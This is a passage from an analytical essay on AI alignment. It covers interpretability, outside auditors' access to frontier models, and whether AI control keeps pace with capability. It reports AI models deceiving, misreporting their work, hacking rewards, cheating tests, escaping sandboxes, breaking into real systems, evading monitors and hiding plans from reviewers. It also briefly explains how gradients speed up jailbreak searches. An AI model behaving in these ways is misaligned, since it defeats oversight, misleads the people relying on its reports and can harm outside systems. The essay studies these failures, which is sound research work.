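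One response is to look for concepts without using human labels. The post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* links the chess study to this problem, and notes that the researcher Collin Burns has argued that this approach should scale to superhuman systems. A method that isn't trained on human answers should be less likely to copy human mistakes. But someone still has to work out which discovered direction represents whether the diamond is really there, and another direction that looks almost the same may represent what people believe about the diamond.

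### Does training make understanding unnecessary?

AlphaZero is a good example of Pope's point that people can shape an AI system without understanding it. Gradient descent gave it concepts that surprised world champions, and its developers didn't have to understand any of them. Unfamiliar concepts do no harm if the aim is to win at chess.

Shaping works in chess because the rules decide who won. In the diamond example, the owners' judgement of the video is the score, and the gradient can't favour one reporter over another if both earn the same score. Shaping can therefore produce good behaviour from concepts nobody understands, as long as the score tracks what people want. When the score depends on what people believe, they still need to understand the concepts. The same problem arises more widely when supervisors can't judge an AI's work.

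If gradient descent favours simple solutions, as Belrose expects, that might still help. If the predictor's concepts resemble human ones, translating them should take little computation, and simulating a whole person's reasoning should take more. Gradient descent would then favour the honest reporter. But the further the predictor's concepts depart from human ones, the longer the translation gets, while simulating a person gets no harder. The simulator could eventually become the simpler solution. A lot therefore depends on whether models' concepts become more like human ones as the models grow.

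### Are models' concepts becoming more human?

Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. They reject the view they call automatic convergence, that the gap will close as models scale. But superhuman skill may not require new concepts. Schut and colleagues list several possible sources of it, including computing power alone and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge.

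*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) offers some encouragement, because it found that probes could read many human chess concepts from a network that had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level, looking for six concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 80% to 85% in early layers but only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

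Their experiment compares layers of one model, though, so it can't show what happens as models get stronger. Late layers may just drop information that the model no longer needs to choose its move. Another of their results suggests instead that concepts are easier to read when the model plays well. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the model plays much worse and the probes were less accurate. For knight outposts, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. Part of this drop probably comes from training the probes on ordinary chess.

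Much of the research on convergence compares models with one another. The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of the world. Researchers test this by giving two models the same inputs and checking whether both treat the same ones as similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher on such tests merely because they are larger. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the data to estimate the score that chance would produce. For example, if two models score 0.6 but still score 0.5 after their inputs are randomly mismatched, most of the 0.6 reflects size.

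After the correction, convergence in the overall layout of the representations largely disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models and found that agreement was weaker, and grew less with model capacity, under stricter tests. But *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models agreed strongly on the overall layout and less on neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies can reach different conclusions because they use different criteria for agreement.

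Even if all large models had the same concepts, those concepts could be unfamiliar to people. A tool built to read one model would then be more likely to work on others, but people would be no better at understanding what it found.

Comparisons between language models and people have had mixed results. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes studies in which larger language models predicted brain activity better. But larger models also have more activations, which gives researchers more numbers to fit the brain data with. The review describes one study that controlled for this, and there the benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

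*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models' ratings of meaning with people's. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). The paper suggests that scale helps most with the kinds of meaning a model can recover from text. Emotion and animacy matter for alignment because an AI that misjudges what is alive, or how someone feels, may also misjudge what counts as harm.

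## Who can look inside frontier models today?

Anyone who wants to know which concepts a frontier model uses first needs access to its activations, and very few people have it. Companies often say they give outsiders "access", but the word covers at least four things:

- Outputs are the model's answers. They sometimes include its raw written reasoning, or answers from a version without the usual refusals.
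- Internals are the weights, activations and gradients, so this is white-box access.
- Records include training data, source code, transcripts of what agents did, and the company's own test results.
- Staff are the people who built the model and know where its problems are likely to be.

Outside evaluators can have broad access to a company without looking inside its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Its examples of systems include monitoring tools, training environments and internal models, all of which an evaluator could study without examining a model's activations.

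### Why auditors might need the internals

The best-known argument for giving auditors more than a model's outputs is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret what it is doing, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it would not otherwise show. They also want auditors to see records such as training methods and internal test results.

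White-box access reduces the work of finding attacks on a model. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 words that make a model ignore its safety training when added to a request, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words. There are 2 million ways to change one of the 20 words, and an auditor with black-box access has to run the model on each change to see which helps most. With gradients, one run and one backward pass give a rough estimate for all 2 million, and the auditor can then run the model on only the most promising 500. The auditor still has to run those because gradients are accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is a larger one.

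Tests that rely on outputs also suffer from evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons that testing only the finished model is not enough. Anthropic's blackmail experiment suppressed Sonnet 4.5's concepts of testing and fakery, which an auditor with only outputs could not have done.

Companies can reduce the gap by giving auditors better outputs. METR (2026) reports that in June OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final version, and the model's raw written reasoning. A model that doesn't refuse gives auditors some of what they would otherwise get from fine-tuning. Written reasoning can reveal a model's motive without anyone reading its activations, but it is a weaker substitute with models like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI itself found harder to monitor.

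### Inside the companies

Only the developers have all four kinds of access, and not all of their employees do. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that, to prevent theft, it requires a second person to authorise access to model weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A researcher can still study activations with tools that run inside those systems, without being able to take away a copy of the model.

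Outsiders who want to check a company's results usually have to ask the company to run the tests. When Dehaene and Naccache raised questions about Claude's J-space, Anthropic ran the experiments. Nanda's replication used an open-weight model instead of Claude.

AI agents may also have access. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their research. They want assessors to check what these agents have permission to do and whether the agents can get round the restrictions. A company could keep outsiders away from its weights while giving agents wide access to the systems that train the next model.

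Employees can't freely share what they find. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, according to a November post in the AI newsletter thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The newsletter points out that the firings could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

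### How far assessors got before November

For several years, outside testing mostly meant sending prompts to a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat broader access, with some testers getting early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

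In March 2026, METR also carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This required access to the monitoring systems rather than to the models' internals, so its success is only weak evidence about the value of reading activations.

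The August investigation at OpenAI was more limited. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first allowed the three researchers only two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had plenty of transcripts but couldn't query the main model. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

Companies also had some control over what METR published. METR evaluated Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports looser terms for METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, under which Anthropic could review and edit the summary and METR approved the final text.

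### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors. The terms of access differ a lot.

| Assessor | What it examines | OpenAI staff it can speak to | What it can publish |
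|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | People on an approved list, and it can ask for others | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None mentioned | Its findings, after redaction |
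| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Researchers approved by OpenAI | One report, covering released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work | Findings as the work goes on |

The newsletter's quoted descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work don't include how long the work lasted. OpenAI and METR have "preliminarily agreed" on a second, broader study of monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

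The terms on publication matter as much as the length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident mainly involved an unreleased research model. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model like that, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

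Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in any monitoring records it can access, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

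Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an assessor's right to describe its own limits as essential. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask OpenAI for more access, and though OpenAI decides, Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Reporting refusals doesn't give Transluce more access, but it helps readers tell a clean result from an unfinished check. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, though a company could also use it to soften bad news.

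### Which of the four will read activations?

Only Goodfire's assessment clearly involves model internals. Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse models during training. An outside group will therefore be able to look for problems before a model is released.

But Goodfire is also the least like an auditor. Its stated objective is monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. The newsletter says the arrangement resembles contract work but welcomes the additional interpretability help for OpenAI. It also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

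The other three assessors will work mainly with outputs and records. METR can run checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the chosen training run to see what they write, and it can read transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce gets raw written reasoning, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Apollo gets checkpoints, training data and records of interventions during training.

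ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including "model checkpoints". A checkpoint is a file of weights, so this could mean white-box access, but it could equally mean that assessors can only send prompts to an old version of the model. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the descriptions of Apollo's and METR's work mention activations, so I assume assessors can only send prompts until one of these organizations reports otherwise.

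This may suit the three organisations' aims. METR is studying misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed, and reading thousands of transcripts is a sensible way to begin. But one of Apollo's four questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, and written records alone can't answer that if some of the reasoning is never written down.

### The objections, and OpenAI's reply

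Critics mostly object that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter anyone with a complaint.

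Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly, with access to code and infrastructure close to that of an employee studying the same questions. According to the newsletter, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which its author considers an evaluator's main job. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

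OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and get official statements about things they learn informally.

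The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI should decide each request for access. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. They also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Compared with that, six weeks is very short for a company whose models may change several times a year.

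### Anthropic and Accenture

As described, Anthropic's arrangement is closer to an employee's access, but it raises more questions about independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Observing training could include reading activations, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in its description.

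Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do good work, but it has more to lose from a damning report than a nonprofit would. Anthropic accepts that the industry hasn't settled standards for access, reporting and funding, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace.

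METR is also investigating cases in which Claude models got out of Anthropic's cybersecurity test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### Governments

Governments could in principle demand access that companies won't offer, but most of their access so far has been voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where this arrangement fell short. After a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version because it lacked adequate access even to its outputs.

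The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 it had with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway (2026), *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. It concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway argues that this arrangement is too close to the industry to count as independent oversight, and wants independent research institutes with their own computing power.

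The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through a model's ordinary interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. This broad wording probably covers weights and activations, though it mentions neither. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 and can fine a company that refuses access.

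None of these three bodies appears to have published a result that relied on the weights or activations of a closed frontier model. They may have done work they haven't disclosed, particularly the American centre, which works on sensitive subjects. To use such access, a government would also need people who could interpret the findings, and those people mostly work for the companies.

Other rules mainly require outside checks and specify little about access to model internals. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to independent external evaluations.

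Courts and regulators could also gain access to records and staff. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, so the state may eventually see things that OpenAI's assessors can't. That would take a long time, though, and would help more with explaining past failures than with catching the next one.

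### Independent researchers

Anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Most of the public evidence on probes, autoencoders and steering comes from these models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index.

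A four-month lag is short enough for many purposes. If deception probes fail on an open-weight model today, developers of closed models have good reason to test their own. But the lag is measured between released models, and companies use their most capable models internally before release. If a company had used a model for three months before releasing it, independent researchers would be working about seven months behind the company's own staff. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on benchmarks may also differ from it in training data and safety training, so finding a hidden aim in one is weak evidence about whether the other has it.

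Unlike embedded assessors, independent researchers can usually read every activation but rarely have the training data, the logs or anyone to interview. If a probe finds something odd, they may have no way to learn which stage of training produced it.

Model size is also a barrier. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than any single chip can hold. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that even METR gets computing credits from the companies it works with.

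### Can outsiders examine weights without holding them?

Companies have a serious reason to guard weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model and fine-tune away its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copy. Outsiders working on site may also pick up trade secrets by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, vetting them, and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also mention that outsiders may uncover improprieties that damage a company's reputation or create legal risks, a reason for restricting access that companies are less likely to advertise.

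Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them and make the test worthless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines how cryptography and specialised hardware could protect both developers and evaluators.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has now tried this on a closed model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises its test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which worked roughly as follows:

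1. Both parties approved the code that would run the test.
2. The hardware provided evidence that it was running that code and nothing else.
3. The encrypted weights and encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's computer system.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. In AVERI's test, the weights stayed secret and the evaluators saw only outputs, so they had black-box access with better protection. Flash-Lite is also a small model, well behind the frontier.

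The same approach might work for reading internals if the approved code included a probe. The amount of data exported would matter a great deal. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token. The activations for the 1,300 transcripts in the August investigation, at a million tokens each, would take up 2.6 petabytes, and a rival could use data like that to help train a copy of the model. A single probe score takes up two bytes per token, a million times less.

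This would suit a test that both sides had agreed on in advance, such as running a known deception probe on a new model. It would suit open-ended investigation much less well, because researchers looking for something unexpected keep changing their code, and the company would have to approve each version. For open-ended work, placing an interpretability researcher inside the company, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Goodfire, is probably more practical.

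## Does the case for optimism weaken as capabilities rise?

Embedded assessors can at best check the models a company has now. Belrose and Pope also made a claim about models that nobody has built yet. Ryan Greenblatt quotes it in a comment on Byrnes's post. They wrote that even superhuman AI will stay much more controllable than people for the foreseeable future, and that since "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation", the process could probably continue indefinitely. This reasoning has three premises:

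1. Developers can control today's AIs more easily than anyone can control people.
2. Control keeps pace with capability.
3. Each generation helps people control the next.

Few critics dispute the first premise for existing models. Sam Marks listed much the same advantages as Belrose and Pope. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* says rewards should easily shape AIs below some level of capability, and its author had earlier predicted that weak systems could oversee other weak systems. Good behaviour in today's models therefore does little to settle the dispute, because both sides expected it.

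### Which level of capability?

Marks asked which AIs the essay was about. He was "very optimistic" about models not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about much smarter AIs that developers align in a laboratory and then release into the world, where many of their interactions are with other AIs and hard to monitor. He guessed that Belrose and Pope meant the first kind, because they claimed full control over an AI's inputs and wrote little about supervising work that people can't judge.

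Greenblatt pointed out that the essay does cover superhuman AI. But it does this by extrapolation, so its argument there depends on the second and third premises. Belrose replied to Byrnes that her case holds wherever developers use white-box optimisation. That reply addresses which designs the case covers, but not how capable the AI can be.

Marks also gave a reason why a good record at one capability level might not carry over to the next. A model that knows people rate it by pressing a thumbs-up button could come to value either the button press or the person's satisfaction. The two occur together throughout training, so the ratings don't show which one the model values. A model can only value the button press once it knows the button exists. Similarly, training rewards a model for tricking its supervisor only once the model can do so without being caught.

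### What the supervisor can't judge

Suppose a model is being trained on hard research tasks. Honest work earns 1 point 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, while a fabricated result earns 1 point unless the supervisor catches it. If the supervisor catches 90% of fabrications, fabricating earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards honesty. If the tasks become harder to check and the supervisor catches only 30%, fabricating earns 0.7, and the same training pushes the model towards fabrication. The switch happens when the catch rate falls below 40%, and the model's honesty just above that point doesn't show that the switch is near.

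A developer could increase the penalty for getting caught. If a caught fabrication loses five times full marks, a model gains from fabricating only when the supervisor catches fewer than about 7% of fabrications. But no penalty works if the supervisor can't tell fabricated work from honest work at all, and a heavy penalty also punishes honest work that the supervisor mistakes for fabrication.

White-box access makes it efficient to train an AI on a supervisor's scores, but the gradient only shows how to raise those scores, whether or not they are right. Soares made a related argument that when AIs act on long plans, more abstract feedback does less to tie their motives to what the trainers hoped for.

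Flawed scores have caused problems at Anthropic. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and rolled back three days of training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had problems such as exploitable scoring, broken tasks or wrong settings.

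To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or looked possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it runs in), attack internal and outside systems, and rewrite its own reward function. Anthropic didn't see comparably dangerous behaviour in the same model before this training, or in the models it had released. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it probably overstates the effect of training in which only a minority are flawed. Still, Anthropic could fix the environments only because it eventually noticed the flaws.

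Some flaws are hard to recognise even when people look for them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. The researchers think alignment research is full of such tasks, such as deciding whether a good score on an honesty test means that a model will be honest in deployment. Researchers can't safely check this by giving a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitute tests and have to judge how much the results prove.

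A commenter on *Some quick thoughts* objected that checking work, such as reviewing a paper, often takes less time than producing it. This is clearly true of proofs and much code, where correctness is well defined, but less clearly true of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Their example is the nineteenth-century belief in an ether that carried light waves, which physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Physicists could correct the mistake because experiments could expose it safely.

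### Are models becoming more controllable?

In 2023 Pope wrote that AIs become more controllable and more robust as they scale. He cited a series of OpenAI models from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, each of which he considered more robustly aligned than the last, and he saw no strong reason to expect a sudden reversal.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports him, including the fall in flagged misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release planned for October.

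Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Rewards for finishing tasks may have produced both changes, but OpenAI had not found the cause when it cancelled the release.

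An optimist can fairly count this as a success for shaping. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes how OpenAI noticed the problem before release and planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later. This is roughly the loop Belrose had in mind, in which developers notice a problem, choose a correction and apply it.

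The correction may have been incomplete, though. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the new models. These models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

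The newsletter's author thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. Evaluation awareness could make tests more misleading. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises half of them, it misbehaves in 5% of tests overall. A successor that recognises 90% would misbehave in only 1%, a fivefold improvement in test results with no change in its underlying tendencies. Flat scores are therefore compatible with better, equal or worse behaviour in deployment, and developers need some way to tell which they have.

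Bowkis and colleagues report that cheating and false claims of success seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People tend to give more capable models harder tasks, so a new model could behave better than the old one on every task given to both and still misbehave more often in use. In that case, Pope's trend could hold and the critics' worries could still be justified.

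Pope based his trend on OpenAI's models, but the company is less confident than he was. In September it disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour, including one in which a model wrote instructions in its summaries for later versions of itself to ignore normal constraints. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*, the company said the industry had not solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

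### Passing on alignment, or only containing the next model

Greenblatt thought the extrapolation works if each generation can make sure the next is fairly strongly aligned with its aims. The second generation then wants the third to be aligned too, and helps align it.

He contrasted this with a weaker kind of control, in which people might use monitoring, audits and restrictions to get a lot of useful work from a new model they don't trust while stopping it from causing a catastrophe. If they ask it to help align its successor, they have to check that work, and the successor's tasks will be even harder to check. Greenblatt's counterexample is a world in which every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned and acts on that misalignment once its tasks become extremely hard for people to oversee. Containment would work in every generation before that point, and people could infer nothing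 from that success about what happens afterward.

Marks agreed, and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He asked them for an argument beyond a feeling that repeated design should work. Without one, he didn't think the risk of a failure somewhere in the chain could be below 1%.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding that figure is. If each handover succeeds with probability 0.95, and the handovers are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

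0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

To keep the total risk over ten handovers to 1%, each would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The handovers probably aren't independent, which could help or hurt. If every generation relies on the same method, they may succeed or fail together. For example, if there is a 95% chance that the method works at every level and a 5% chance that it works at none, all ten handovers succeed 95% of the time. But a handover that only appeared to succeed can make later ones more likely to fail, because a slightly misaligned model helps train its successor. Later handovers may also be harder in themselves. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time, all ten succeed only about 37% of the time.

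A failure also isn't final if someone notices it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. If developers catch and repair four failures in five, the share of handovers that fail permanently drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten succeed rises from 60% to about 90%. The optimists' conclusion therefore depends at least as much on detecting failures as on avoiding them.

Combining detection tests also helps less when their errors are correlated. Three tests that each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time would all miss it only once in a thousand cases if their errors were unrelated, but could all miss it one time in ten if they shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers will treat results as more independent than they are, because AIs doing research share weights and training data, and human researchers share assumptions. The overall safety assessment could then be badly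 wrong even if every individual result in it is correct.

Reading a model's activations could help if this method fails in different ways from behavioural tests. But someone would still have to judge what a probe's result implies about a more capable model.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

AI systems have already started to help align other AI systems. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported what happened when Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five Claude agents worked on each failure in parallel, repeating these steps for up to 48 hours:

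1. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained a small open-weight model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

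The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 85% afterwards has closed 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving on just one.

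For all ten failures, the winning methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that for deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors Claude. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The trained models also followed instructions less well in all ten cases, and the check for side effects was loose enough to pass a drop of around 11 points.

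Another experiment comes closer to the third premise. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

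This is encouraging for Belrose and Pope, since a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage where Anthropic's flawed environments did their damage.

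In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. After 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the starting point and a model trained on correct answers. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers, which they would not have for a superhuman model working on a question nobody can answer.

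The August study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), has the same limit. It presents the work as a way to help safety research keep pace, but acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A failure that first appears in frontier models may have no benchmark. Claude's methods also relied heavily on existing research. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed the approach of one earlier paper, and in single runs on the same problem, removing the literature survey cut the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%. The title of a later version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

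Chen and colleagues' monitor also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was itself a copy of Opus 4.8, and the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Is enough labour enough?

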